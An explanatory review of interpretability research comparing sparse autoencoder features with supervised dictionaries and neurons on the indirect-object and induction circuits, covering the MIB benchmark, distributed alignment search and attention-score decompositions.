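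Changing a label in the activation takes one subtraction and one addition. To change the indirect object to $x$, they compute

$$\mathbf a_{IO\leftarrow x}(p)=\mathbf a(p)+\mathbf u_{IO=x}-\mathbf u_{IO=IO(p)}$$

Suppose activations have two coordinates and average $(1,\,1)$ overall, $(3,\,1)$ on prompts where the indirect object is Mary, and $(0,\,2)$ where it is Anna. Subtracting the overall average gives a direction of $(2,\,0)$ for Mary and $(-1,\,1)$ for Anna. To change Mary to Anna, the edit subtracts the first direction and adds the second, so an activation of $(3.6,\,0.4)$ becomes $(0.6,\,1.4)$. The rest of the activation stays the same, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

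Makelov and colleagues test such an edit by comparing it with the true change. They replace "Mary" with "Anna" in the prompt, run the model, and transplant the resulting activation into the original run. The *edit accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the edit and the transplant lead the model to the same next token. They edit a whole class of heads at once, such as all the S-inhibition heads, because editing one head has little effect. In the 2024 version of their paper, they report that the edit accuracy of supervised edits was always above 80%. They set aside edits to the subject's name, where the model mostly gave the matching answer even with no edit.

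With the supervised dictionaries, as with SAE features, an attention score splits into one term for each pair of query and key directions. For the name mover L10H0, most of these terms were close to zero. The large ones included the subject's name in the query with the same name in the key, and position with position, as the head-level account predicts. But there was also a negative term for the indirect object's name, so L10H0 attends less to both names and relies on position to tell them apart. The other two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, don't do this. Their outputs carry the indirect object's name into L10H0's query, which explains how the query can contain that name before L10H0 attends to it.

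### Sufficiency and necessity

Makelov and colleagues put the supervised dictionaries and the SAEs through three tests. The first covers the reconstruction as a whole. A reconstruction is *sufficient* if the model can still do the task when $\hat{\mathbf a}$ replaces $\mathbf a$, which is the same as splicing in the dictionary. It is *necessary* if the model fails when only the error term is left. To check this, the researchers replace each activation with

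$$\mathbb E[\mathbf a]+(\mathbf a-\hat{\mathbf a})$$

If the error term holds nothing useful, this should do as much damage as mean ablation. With $m$ for the average logit difference, the necessity score is

$$1-\frac{\left|m_{\text{error only}}-m_{\text{mean}}\right|}{\left|m_{\text{full}}-m_{\text{mean}}\right|}$$

For a full model with a logit difference of 3.3, the score is 0.8 if mean ablation lowers the difference to 0.3 and leaving only the error term lowers it to 0.9.

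The supervised dictionaries did well on both parts, as did SAEs trained only on IOI prompts, called task SAEs. At nearly every place in the circuit, the task SAEs recovered the logit difference to within 20%, measured against mean ablation, with fewer than 25 features active. SAEs trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, did noticeably worse. The IOI prompts repeat the same 216 names, while any given name is rare on the web, so the result fits the guess by Kissane and colleagues that dictionaries trained on general text lack features for particular names.

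### Editing one label with few features

A dictionary could pass the first test and still mix all three labels together in every feature. In the second test, called *sparse control*, the researchers try to change one label by exchanging a few features. No SAE feature comes marked "Mary", so they look for the best exchange separately for each prompt. If $\mathbf a_s$ is the original activation and $\mathbf a_t$ the one from the changed prompt, they choose at most $k$ features to remove (the set $R$) or add (the set $A$), which gives the edited activation

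$$\mathbf a_{new}=\mathbf a_s+\sum_{j\in A}g_j\,\mathbf d_j-\sum_{j\in R}f_j\,\mathbf d_j$$

Here $\mathbf d_j$ is a feature's direction, and $f_j$ and $g_j$ are its strengths in $\mathbf a_s$ and $\mathbf a_t$. The best exchange is the one that brings $\mathbf a_{new}$ closest to $\mathbf a_t$. Finding it exactly would take too long, so a greedy search is used instead. The smallest useful value of $k$ is 2, which removes one feature and adds another and so matches a supervised edit.

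Counting features isn't enough. A dictionary could have a separate feature for every combination of IO, S and Pos, about 93,000 in all. Exchanging one feature would then make any edit perfectly, but only by overwriting the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit throws away. The weight of feature $i$, with strength $f_i$, is

$$\text{weight}(i)=\frac{(f_i\mathbf d_i)^{\top}(\hat{\mathbf a}-\mathbf b_{dec})}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf a}-\mathbf b_{dec}\rVert^2}$$

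and the weights of all the active features add up to 1. An edit that removes a total weight near 1 has kept almost nothing.

The results depended heavily on the type of SAE and its training text. In the 2024 version, the researchers covered only standard SAEs and concluded that these fell short of supervised dictionaries. They added two newer designs in the 2025 version, published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A *TopK* SAE keeps a fixed number of the most active features on each input and sets the rest to zero. A *gated* SAE determines whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

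| Dictionary | Training data | Result when changing one label |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | IOI prompts with labels | More than 80% agreement after exchanging one feature for another |
| TopK and gated SAEs | IOI prompts | Competitive with the supervised dictionary at two features, TopK especially |
| Standard SAE | IOI prompts | Markedly worse at two features, and only slightly better with more |
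| SAE with frozen random directions | IOI prompts | Much worse than the same SAE with learned directions |
| Standard SAE | General web text | Often needed 32 features or more for a noticeable effect, and sometimes failed even then |

The TopK result is good evidence that an SAE can separate these labels without seeing them. But the researchers trained those SAEs only on IOI prompts and allowed three active features, to match the three directions in the supervised dictionary. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know to choose three. The researchers also didn't use IOI to test TopK or gated SAEs trained on general text, as SAEs normally are, so the 2025 version leaves open whether the newer designs would fix the problems with those dictionaries.

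A small side experiment tested TopK SAEs trained on general text. It used a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. The prompts described a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ended "really loved both". After a supervised edit to the animal, the model ranked the new animal first among six 73% of the time, close to the 77% for the true change. Exchanging up to eight SAE features did not produce the full effect, but eight may have been too few because these SAEs had 32 or 64 features active at once.

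Standard SAEs could do better on an easier task, a version of greater-than with only 20 possible starting years. Exchanging two features of a task SAE gave the same answer as the true change 90% of the time, compared with 38% with no edit.

The drop in edit accuracy with a frozen decoder confirms that the learned directions matter for this task. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues also reported that these frozen SAEs did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on web text. This is weaker evidence against the ordinary SAEs than it seems, because the frozen SAEs' encoders were still trained on IOI prompts and could learn when to activate each random direction on exactly the sentences in the test.

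The SAEs trained on web text were also fairly weak. Between 20% and 90% of their features were almost never active, depending on the place in the model, and most of the SAEs recovered between 40% and 90% of the model's prediction loss relative to mean ablation. Makelov and colleagues say that they did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, because they mainly wanted to try out the tests, and that tuning might improve the results significantly. Newer designs did improve the results, so the 32-feature result is better read as a measurement of one set of dictionaries from 2024 than as a limit on what features can do.

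### Matching features to labels

For the third test, Makelov and colleagues compare the prompts on which a feature is active with the prompts that fit a description, such as "the indirect object is Mary". *Precision* is the share of the feature's active prompts that fit the description, and *recall* is the share of fitting prompts on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

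Each feature gets the highest-scoring description from a list that includes single labels, combinations such as "the subject is John and comes first", and groups of up to ten names. For SAEs trained on web text, the 2024 version allowed groups of up to 30 names.

Many features in both kinds of SAE scored above 0.8, and their descriptions fit the known jobs of the heads. For instance, the name movers' outputs have features for the indirect object's name, and the queries have features for position. Some details were new. Only L7H3 has many features for whether a name is usually male or female. The duplicate-token heads in layer 0 have features almost only for the subject's name, while the one in layer 3 also has features for position.

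The researchers then removed features according to their F1 scores. In task SAEs, keeping only the features that scored at least 0.6 often preserved much of the logit difference, and removing them destroyed much of it. However, a threshold of 0.6 is lenient for position. Half of the prompts are ABBA, so a feature that is active on every prompt has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for "ABBA", which gives an F1 score of 0.67. It would count as a position feature even though it doesn't distinguish the two orders.

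A feature with a high score can also have a loose description. Makelov and colleagues mention a feature for indirect objects that begin with "E". On web text, it is active just before words that begin with "E". They display what is apparently the same feature, from the name mover L9H9, with an F1 score of 0.86 for a group of 23 names. Only 12 of these names begin with "E", and the others include Keith, Paige and Dave.

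### Features that go missing and features that multiply

L10H0's query at the end of the prompt contains all three labels, which makes it a good place to test which of them an SAE finds features for. Removing either the subject's name or the indirect object's name from this query changes the logit difference by about 0.5, so the model uses both. But the task SAEs found features for most indirect objects and hardly any for subjects.

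Makelov and colleagues call this *feature occlusion*. To check that bad training settings weren't the cause, they trained SAEs with 1,024 to 8,192 features and a wide range of sparsity penalties. They used 100,000 prompts, which is more than the number of possible label combinations. For about 85% of the names, the best SAEs had a feature that detected the name as the indirect object with an F1 score of at least 0.5. For names as the subject, no SAE had such a feature for more than 22 of the 216 names.

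The likely cause is that the supervised dictionary's directions for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects, so leaving them out increases the SAE's reconstruction error more. Makelov and colleagues tested this by subtracting part of the indirect object's direction from every activation before training. The more they subtracted, the more subject features the SAE found. They also got the effect with artificial activations made of one longer and one shorter random vector, but only when they required a very close match between features and vectors.

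Occlusion is a more worrying failure for work on circuits than high reconstruction error. A researcher who examined only this query's SAE features would conclude that the query encodes a lot about the indirect object and little about the subject, when the model depends on both about equally.

The position label had the opposite problem, *over-splitting*. It has only two values, so two features would be enough, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features. Each was active on a small set of prompts that had the same order of names but no other obvious connection. SAEs with different random starting points or training prompts produced similar splits more often than chance would predict, so accidents of training can't fully explain them.

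A toy example suggests that the training objective itself rewards splitting one variable into many features, so more training data would not remove the incentive. Makelov and colleagues drew points in 100 dimensions from two round clouds, centred at $\boldsymbol\mu$ and $-\boldsymbol\mu$. A dictionary of 1,000 features, with directions drawn at random from a scaled-down copy of the same clouds, had a lower total loss than the obvious dictionary of one feature per cloud at every sparsity penalty they tried. The extra features can presumably reconstruct some of the random scatter inside each cloud that two features miss.

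Over-splitting makes features hard to use individually. If ten features together mark ABBA prompts, removing one has little effect, and the texts that activate it may suggest a narrow meaning it doesn't have. The researchers add that over-splitting isn't necessarily an error, because the sparsest description of what the model represents might not include a binary label.

### Interchange interventions and learned subspaces

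MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues that supplied the CPR and CMD scores, has a second track for finding a single variable inside a model. Researchers first write a simple procedure, with named variables, that the model might follow. They then look for the part of an activation that plays the role of one of those variables.

The test is an *interchange intervention*. For two-digit addition, the procedure has a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the base prompt is $17+25$ and the other prompt is $30+47$, only the base prompt requires a carry, so copying the variable's value from the other prompt into the base prompt should change the answer from 42 to 32. Researchers do the same inside the language model, copying only the features that are supposed to hold the carry. The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the model and the procedure give the same answer after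 the copying.

The prompt pairs can also separate variables that normally change together. In one task, the prompt states that a box is brown, and the model picks the letter of the right colour from a list. Suppose the right choice is fourth in the base prompt, with the letter D, and second in the other prompt, with the letter Q. Copying the answer's position from the other prompt into the base prompt should make the model output "B", the letter of the base prompt's second choice, while copying the answer's letter should make it output "Q".

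Mueller and colleagues compare several ways to choose what to copy from the residual stream. The crudest is to copy the whole vector. Another is to learn a *mask*, a yes-or-no choice for each unit, that maximizes the score on training prompts. They learn masks over three kinds of unit: the vector's own coordinates, its principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them), and the features of publicly available SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The "neurons" in their conclusion are the residual-stream coordinates, not MLP activations or outputs, and they don't form a privileged basis.

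The last method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns new directions instead of choosing from a given set. It starts with random perpendicular directions and adjusts them until exchanging the activation along them gives the highest score. If the columns of $R$ are these directions, each of length 1, and $\mathbf h_b$ and $\mathbf h_c$ are the base activation and the other activation, the new activation is

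$$\mathbf h_{new}=\mathbf h_b+RR^{\top}(\mathbf h_c-\mathbf h_b)$$

For example, let $\mathbf h_b=(1,\,2)$ and $\mathbf h_c=(5,\,3)$. A mask that selects the first coordinate gives $(5,\,2)$. DAS with the single direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$ moves the activation only along that direction, which gives about $(2.9,\,4.6)$.

DAS uses the labels to learn its directions, so Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper bound for unsupervised methods. Comparing the three masks is fairer to SAEs because all three use labels only to select units.

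### Are SAE features better than neurons?

The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1 8B in percent, averaged over layers and sets of prompt pairs. ARC is a set of school science questions, and RAVEL tests whether researchers can change one fact about a city without changing the others.

| Task and variable | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
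| ARC: position of the answer | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| ARC: answer | 88 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 68 |
| Colour question: position of the answer | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Colour question: answer | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Addition: carry | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
| RAVEL: continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| RAVEL: country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| RAVEL: language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |

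The SAE features scored below the coordinates in every row, and also for all eight variables in Gemma-2 2B. When the best layer is used instead of the average, SAE features were ahead by one point in three of the 16 cases. One of the three was the carry in Gemma, where every method was at chance. Another was the continent variable in Gemma, which Mueller and colleagues list on their project page as the only exception to their conclusion about SAEs. They also describe SAEs there as "high-variance".

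These results support the claim in Mueller and colleagues' published abstract that SAE features are "not better than neurons". They don't support the paper's further remark that SAE features are the worst choice "across the board" apart from the whole vector, because on RAVEL, SAE features scored slightly higher than principal components for every variable in both models.

The table of IOI results has no SAE row, so the conclusion about SAEs is based only on the science questions, the colour questions, addition and RAVEL. The row is probably missing because Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma and Llama but ran their IOI experiments on GPT-2 Small.

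For IOI, they tried to separate the token signal from the positional signal in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. The score here is the mean squared error in predicting the logit difference after an exchange, so lower is better.

| Method | Position of the subject | Name of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask over coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask over principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
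| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The best split by whole heads assigned position to L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6, and the name to L8H10. Choosing directions within the heads worked a little better. But an error of 2.2 means that predictions were typically off by about 1.5, which is large compared with a logit difference of around 3.5. For position, DAS hardly improved on a mask over coordinates. The experiment might not have separated good units from mediocre ones even if it had included SAE features.

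On the other tasks, the score doesn't depend on how many units a mask selects. A mask that selects hundreds of coordinates can beat one that selects five SAE features, even if the five would be far easier to understand. The score therefore measures how cleanly a set of units isolates a variable, and is only weak evidence about which units make the better explanation. There are also many more SAE features than coordinates to choose from, which could hurt the SAE masks on the colour questions, where there are only about 100 training examples. This can't be the whole problem, because SAE features also lost on RAVEL, which has 100,000. Over-splitting is another possible cause, because a mask would have to find every feature that a variable is split into. Mueller and colleagues did not tune any of the methods exhaustively.

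### Later entries

The benchmark is open to new methods, and two have since beaten DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that both are extensions of DAS, which one team entered in a competition based on MIB. The simpler one passes the learned directions through a function that squeezes large values. The other also adds a small network during training.

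| Variable in Llama-3.1 8B | DAS | Simpler extension | Extension with a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL: continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| RAVEL: country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| RAVEL: language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Addition: carry | 54 | 53 | no entry |

Nobody entered a method for IOI or ARC. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough network might compute the variable from other information in the activation, in which case a high score would not show that the model has such a variable. The extra network brought almost no gain over the simpler extension, so the scores don't depend on it, but the researchers still ask for more controls. Both entries learn from labels and neither uses a sparse dictionary, so they raise the best scores without changing how SAE features rank against neurons.

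A later method bears more directly on SAEs because it also learns without labels. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations of Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B into as many as 32,000 regions. They describe each activation by the region it falls in and its offset from the centre:

$$\mathbf x=\boldsymbol\mu_k+W_k\mathbf z_k+\boldsymbol\epsilon$$

Here $\boldsymbol\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the ten columns of $W_k$ are the main directions in which activations vary within that region, $\mathbf z_k$ holds the coordinates along those directions, and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is noise. An SAE feature is instead a single direction that must have the same meaning in every region.

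On tasks from MIB, this method did better than large SAEs and beat the mask over coordinates in five of eight cases. It was often close to DAS. This suggests that SAEs did poorly more because they describe everything with separate global directions than because they lack labels. However, each region has a centre and ten directions, so selecting a region gives the method more to work with than selecting an SAE feature. A person would also have more to interpret, although Shafran and colleagues found the regions easy to label and could not directly interpret about 75% of active SAE features from the context.

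### Do labels favour human categories?

All these tests use variables that people chose. A model might divide the task differently, and an SAE that captured its division would then score worse than a dictionary built from human labels. Makelov and colleagues accept that their tests could therefore miss useful dictionaries, and Mueller and colleagues note that a model's concepts may have little to do with those a person would use on the same task.

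Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary whose features each stand for a pair of names, with every name in exactly two pairs. A name's two features together identify it, and the dictionary might work perfectly well for the model. But changing "Mary" to "Anna" could require exchanging four features instead of two, and a feature for the pair Mary and Anna would have an F1 score of only about 0.67 for either name. The researchers think their SAEs came closer to this than to one feature per name, with features for small, overlapping groups of names.

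The researchers reply that the labels came from earlier experiments on the circuit, and that the supervised dictionaries had to pass the same tests before serving as a standard. Some natural labels fail, such as each prompt's first, second and third names, which gave poor reconstructions. A more flexible set, with separate directions for the same name in first and second place, produced almost the same reconstructions as the original three labels, so the simpler set doesn't seem to be missing much. The test of sufficiency and necessity uses no labels to judge an SAE, and the search for edits can pick any features for any prompt, whatever the features mean. Finally, the researchers argue that people want to control and check models in terms they understand, so a dictionary that makes this difficult has a practical disadvantage even if it represents the model accurately.

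For the MIB tasks, DAS provides further evidence that the model represents the labelled variables. If a model did not represent the position of an answer as a separate quantity, it should be hard to find a subspace that transfers only the position to new prompts. DAS found one that works most of the time, so the model seems to represent position separately, and the SAE features isolate it less well than they could. The evidence is weaker for the carry, where even DAS's best average score was 54%.

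The labels limit which distinctions the tests can detect. Because Pos doesn't separate the order of the names from their place relative to "and", a dictionary that tracked only one would score the same as a dictionary that tracked only the other. The supervised dictionary can show where the model uses position, as it did for L10H0, but researchers can label position relative to "and" only if they think of it first.

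## Induction heads broken down into features

Features have less room to improve on the head-level explanation of induction than on that of IOI, because the explanation of induction is already a general rule that applies to any pair of tokens. Features could still show where this rule is too simple, or explain the attention patterns that implement it.

### The two-head rule and how well it fits

Induction takes two heads because a head computes each attention score from only two tokens, the current one and an earlier one. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. In the first layer, the score for "Potter" can't depend on what came before it. Once the previous-token head has copied information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter", the induction head's key at that position can match the same head's query at the second "Harry".

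Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, because in ordinary text a head that simply copies plausible words could look as if it were doing induction. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times, and measure the average attention a head gives to the token that induction would predict next. They call this the prefix-matching score, and later researchers often call it the *induction score*. A separate copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

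In a comment published with the same paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tests how much of the heads' work this rule captures. Scherlis replaces a head's attention scores in a two-layer model with idealised ones, then compares the change in loss with the change from ablating the head.

| Head | Idealised attention | Share of the loss difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
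| Previous-token | Always to the preceding token | 99% |
| Induction | To exact matches of the current token, and to the first token of the text | about 65% |
| Induction | The same, plus matches of the last two tokens | about 75% |

The simple rule describes the previous-token head nearly perfectly but misses about a quarter of what the induction head contributes, even when it includes the two-token matches. An account in features would have to recover some of that quarter to be more faithful.

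### A feature for one predicted word

Kissane and colleagues examined in detail one induction feature from an SAE with about 16,000 features, which they trained on the second attention layer of a two-layer model called GELU-2L. The feature is active when "board" should come next by induction. For example, in a text that contains "blackboard" and later "black", it is active on the second "black".

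They first tested whether the feature is *specific*, meaning active only in such cases. A short program marked every token that had appeared earlier in the text followed by "board". Nearly all of the feature's strong activations fell on marked tokens. Many weak activations fell on unmarked ones, some of which were inexact repeats that the program had missed.

The opposite test, *sensitivity*, is whether the feature is active in every such case. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places where the feature was inactive even though the program had marked them. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because the context pointed more strongly to a different repeated word. The miss rate is hard to judge, since a million tokens may contain few repeats involving "board". But the misses suggest that the feature fits the model's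 prediction better than the literal rule does.

They also tested the explanation against two alternatives. On repeated random tokens, the feature was active only for "board", so it doesn't respond to all induction. Nor does it respond whenever the model expects "board". The model confidently predicts "board" after "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but the feature was inactive there until they added an earlier mention of a chalkboard.

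The feature's causes and effects fit the older account. The induction head L1H6 explains 94% of the variation in the feature's activity, and the information comes mostly from earlier "board" tokens. When Kissane and colleagues removed the feature, 82% of the total increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token.

"Board" is one of many such cases. Kissane and colleagues picked out 586 features that depend mainly on L1H6, about 5% of the features that are ever active. For each feature, they found the token whose logit the feature raises most and checked whether the feature was active before later occurrences of that token but not before the first. This pattern held in more than 60% of sampled texts for 450 of the 586 features, compared with 3 of 500 features that depend little on L1H6.

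This is good evidence that the features are real, but they cover less than the head-level rule does. That rule takes one sentence to state and applies to every token, including those in random sequences the model has never seen. The dictionary has a separate entry for each predicted word, and 586 entries cover little of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Kissane and colleagues warn that larger models may need extremely wide SAEs if many families of features have one member per token. The head-level rule is still better for predicting whether the model will repeat a new pair of words.

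### Long and short prefixes

Features were more useful for explaining why a model has several induction heads that seem to do the same job, which the general rule leaves open. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, L5H1 and L5H5. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most closely tied to each. The features for L5H1 were active mainly when at least two tokens matched, as in "A B C … A B", where C should come next. This suggested that L5H1 specialises in long prefixes and L5H5 in short ones.

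They then tested the idea without SAEs by varying how many tokens before the predicted one were repeated in sequences of random tokens. L5H1's induction score was below 0.3 for a single matching token and rose above 0.7 for longer matches. L5H5's score was already about 0.7 for a single matching token.

They also took real passages with a long match and replaced the earlier token of the repeated prefix, so that "A B C … A B" became "A B C … X B". L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43. Consistent with this, L5H1's direct effect on the correct token's logit rose sharply with the length of the match, while L5H5's stayed about the same. In ordinary text, too, when the heads attended strongly to a token, L5H1 was mostly completing long matches and L5H5 was mostly completing one-token matches.

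The usual induction score could not have revealed this difference. When a sequence of 25 random tokens repeats, nearly every token in the second copy has the same predecessor as in the first, so almost all the matches are long and both heads can score well.

The result may also explain why the IOI circuit includes L5H5 but not L5H1. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", the first "John" follows "and" while the second follows a comma, so the repeated prefix is only one token long. L5H1 specialises in long prefixes, so it should contribute little. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it shows how the distinction can predict which heads a model will use on a new task.

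Long-prefix induction was already known. Olsson and colleagues had often seen induction heads that matched several preceding tokens approximately, and Scherlis had measured the two-token matches in the table above. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) had studied two induction heads in a two-layer model without using features and, according to Kissane and colleagues, found long-prefix induction in both. The new idea from the SAEs was that GPT-2 Small divides induction between two heads. A plot of every head's induction score against prefix length would have shown the same division with little effort, but someone would have had to think of making it.

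In *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a report on a two-week research project, Farrell trained SAEs on the queries and keys of individual heads and could not identify a clear difference between GPT-2 Small's induction heads. However, the SAEs were weak. On the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", L5H1's attention to "urs", the token that had followed the first "D", fell from 0.63 to 0.13 with the SAE reconstructions.

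This prompt also slightly complicates the long-prefix account. L5H1 attended strongly to "urs" even though only one token matches exactly, since the first "D" comes after "Mrs" and the second after "Mr". The head might treat "Mr" and "Mrs" as nearly the same, which would fit the approximate matching that Olsson and colleagues described. If so, counting identical tokens understates how much of the prefix matches.

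Farrell's features also describe a different part of the head. Kissane and colleagues' features come from the output of a whole attention layer, and their example texts show the matching passage. Farrell's key features mostly had the form "the preceding token is X", which describes a match of only one token, so telling a long match from a short one would require examining several of these features together.

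### What is lost when attention is frozen

Tracing features with the attention patterns held fixed doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, as the work on IOI showed. For induction, this leaves out the central step, which is determining where the head attends. Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuits among what their work leaves unexplained.

To illustrate the problem with an invented example, take the prompt "Anna Smith met John Brown. Anna", where each name is one token. At the last token, an induction head gives 0.9 of its attention to "Smith" and 0.1 to "Brown". It adds 10 times the attention weight to the logit of each token it attends to, so the logit for "Smith" rises by 9 and the logit for "Brown" by 1. A tracing method that freezes the attention pattern credits the 9 to the "Smith" token in the prompt and the 1 to the "Brown" token. These numbers are correct, but "Anna"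 gets no credit, even though the head predicts "Smith" because "Anna" is repeated.

The explanation fails when the last word changes to "John":

| | Attention to "Smith" | Attention to "Brown" | Added to "Smith" | Added to "Brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, ending in "Anna" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt ending in "John", real model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| Prompt ending in "John", frozen pattern | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |

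When the attention pattern is frozen, the head still favours "Smith". A feature graph built with a frozen pattern can account for the whole logit on the original prompt and still give the wrong answer on the next prompt, while the two-head rule gives the right answer on both.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the researchers' earlier graph of this prompt, features on the first "Sally" connected strongly and directly to the output "Sally". The researchers concede that this is not a useful explanation, because it shows only that the model copied the name. They add that for many prompts, such graphs are useless because they lack information about attention.

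### Explaining attention with pairs of features

The lookup table that Kissane and colleagues built for one path in the IOI circuit is an example of a general method. Besides the terms for pairs of features, an attention score includes terms for the parts of the query and key that don't depend on any feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, from 2026, sets out the full expansion, which with an error term added is

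$$s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big(\sum_{i,j}f_i\,g_j\,\mathbf q_i\cdot\mathbf k_j+\sum_i f_i\,\mathbf q_i\cdot\mathbf k_b+\sum_j g_j\,\mathbf q_b\cdot\mathbf k_j+\mathbf q_b\cdot\mathbf k_b\Big)+\text{error}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of dimensions of the head's queries and keys. Feature $i$ is active with strength $f_i$ at the current token and contributes the query direction $\mathbf q_i$. Feature $j$ is active with strength $g_j$ at the earlier token and contributes the key direction $\mathbf k_j$. The vectors $\mathbf q_b$ and $\mathbf k_b$ are the constant parts of the query and the key. A large $\mathbf q_b \cdot \mathbf k_j$ means the head tends to attend to tokens with feature $j$ whatever the current token is.

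In the invented example, the score for "Smith" must be about 2.2 higher than the score for "Brown" to give attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because $e^{2.2}\approx 9$. The expansion might attribute this difference to one pair of features, "the current token is Anna" and "the preceding token is Anna". If the table also has a term of 2.2 for the same pair with "John", it correctly predicts that attention moves to "Brown" when the last word changes to "John".

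Farrell's experiments show that such features can control a real induction head. On the prompt about the Dursleys, a two-layer attention-only model gives "urs" a probability of 0.89, or 0.88 when SAE reconstructions replace the head's queries and keys. When Farrell removed one feature from the keys, "the preceding token is D", the probability dropped to 0.008. Keeping only that feature and removing the others (about 90 are typically active) left it at 0.78. On repeated random tokens, removing the same feature hurt induction on "D" much more than on other tokens. These results are direct evidence, for individual tokens, of the link that the two-head account proposes. In GPT-2 Small, Ge and colleagues traced the attention of L5H1 to a similar pair of features, one for "Web" and one for tokens that follow "Web".

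Kamath and colleagues apply the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where nobody knows in advance which heads matter. They train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and calculate how much each head contributes to each connection between features in neighbouring layers. If $\mathbf v_s$ and $\mathbf v_t$ are the directions of the source and target features and $a_s$ and $a_t$ their strengths, head $h$ contributes

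$$a_s\,a_t\,(\mathbf v_t^{\top}W^h_{OV}\,\mathbf v_s)\,A^h$$

where $A^h$ is the head's attention weight from the target's token to the source's. They work with neighbouring layers because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. The price is that connections through the MLPs are no longer linear, as they would be with transcoders, and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

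For "Aunt Sally", the attention scores of the important heads came from two kinds of term, one favouring names in general and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the first "Sally", but only where they entered the keys of the important heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted generic names for an aunt. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough, so they suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

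If the heads match "name of an aunt or uncle" rather than the word "Aunt", they should still attend somewhat to "Sally" in a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and ends in "Uncle". The rule about identical tokens doesn't predict this. Testing several such prompts would show whether the features improve prediction or only describe one example in more detail.

A second prompt names the aunt Mary Sue and ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". One pair of features matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and another matched the features for names of aunts and uncles with each other. Pairs that mixed features from these two matches contributed little, so the head seems to run two separate checks and add the results.

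Adding scores in this way could also produce a long-prefix head. As an invented example, suppose that each matching token in a prefix adds 3 to the attention score, and that 50 other tokens have a score of 0. With one match, the attention weight on the right token is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+50)\approx 0.29$. With two, it is $e^{6}/(e^{6}+50)\approx 0.89$. A head could therefore behave as L5H1 does without any feature that represents the whole prefix. The method would have to be applied to L5H1 to find out whether it works this way.

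The expansion explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens, and Kamath and colleagues have to look for important competing tokens by hand. They also leave out the effect of position. If a text mentions two aunts, the model might favour the more recent one, and the pairs described so far don't explain how. The researchers call even their account of the Mary Sue prompt a dramatic oversimplification.

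Position matters most for the previous-token heads. Kamath and colleagues find that the heads that carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" attend mainly because a "first name" feature matches a feature for titles that precede names. But in the two-layer model, Farrell found that nearly every query and key feature of the previous-token head corresponded to one or two positions in the text. In GPT-2 Small's L4H11, each feature spread over 10 to 20 positions. A head that works by position should attend to the preceding token whatever it is, while one that works by content might do so only for names and titles. Scherlis's 99% figure supports the positional explanation, at least in a two-layer model.

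*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) suggests that L4H11 also uses content. It splits the weights of the IOI heads into many small components. On the IOI prompt above, L4H11 attends from "went" back to "John". Among the components that are active only some of the time, the strongest pairs match "follows a name" at "went" with "names" at "John". The information that "went" follows a name can reach that position only through attention, so an earlier head must have supplied it. This induction step may therefore depend on a chain of more than two heads. The study also traces how L5H5 then attends from the second "John" to "went".

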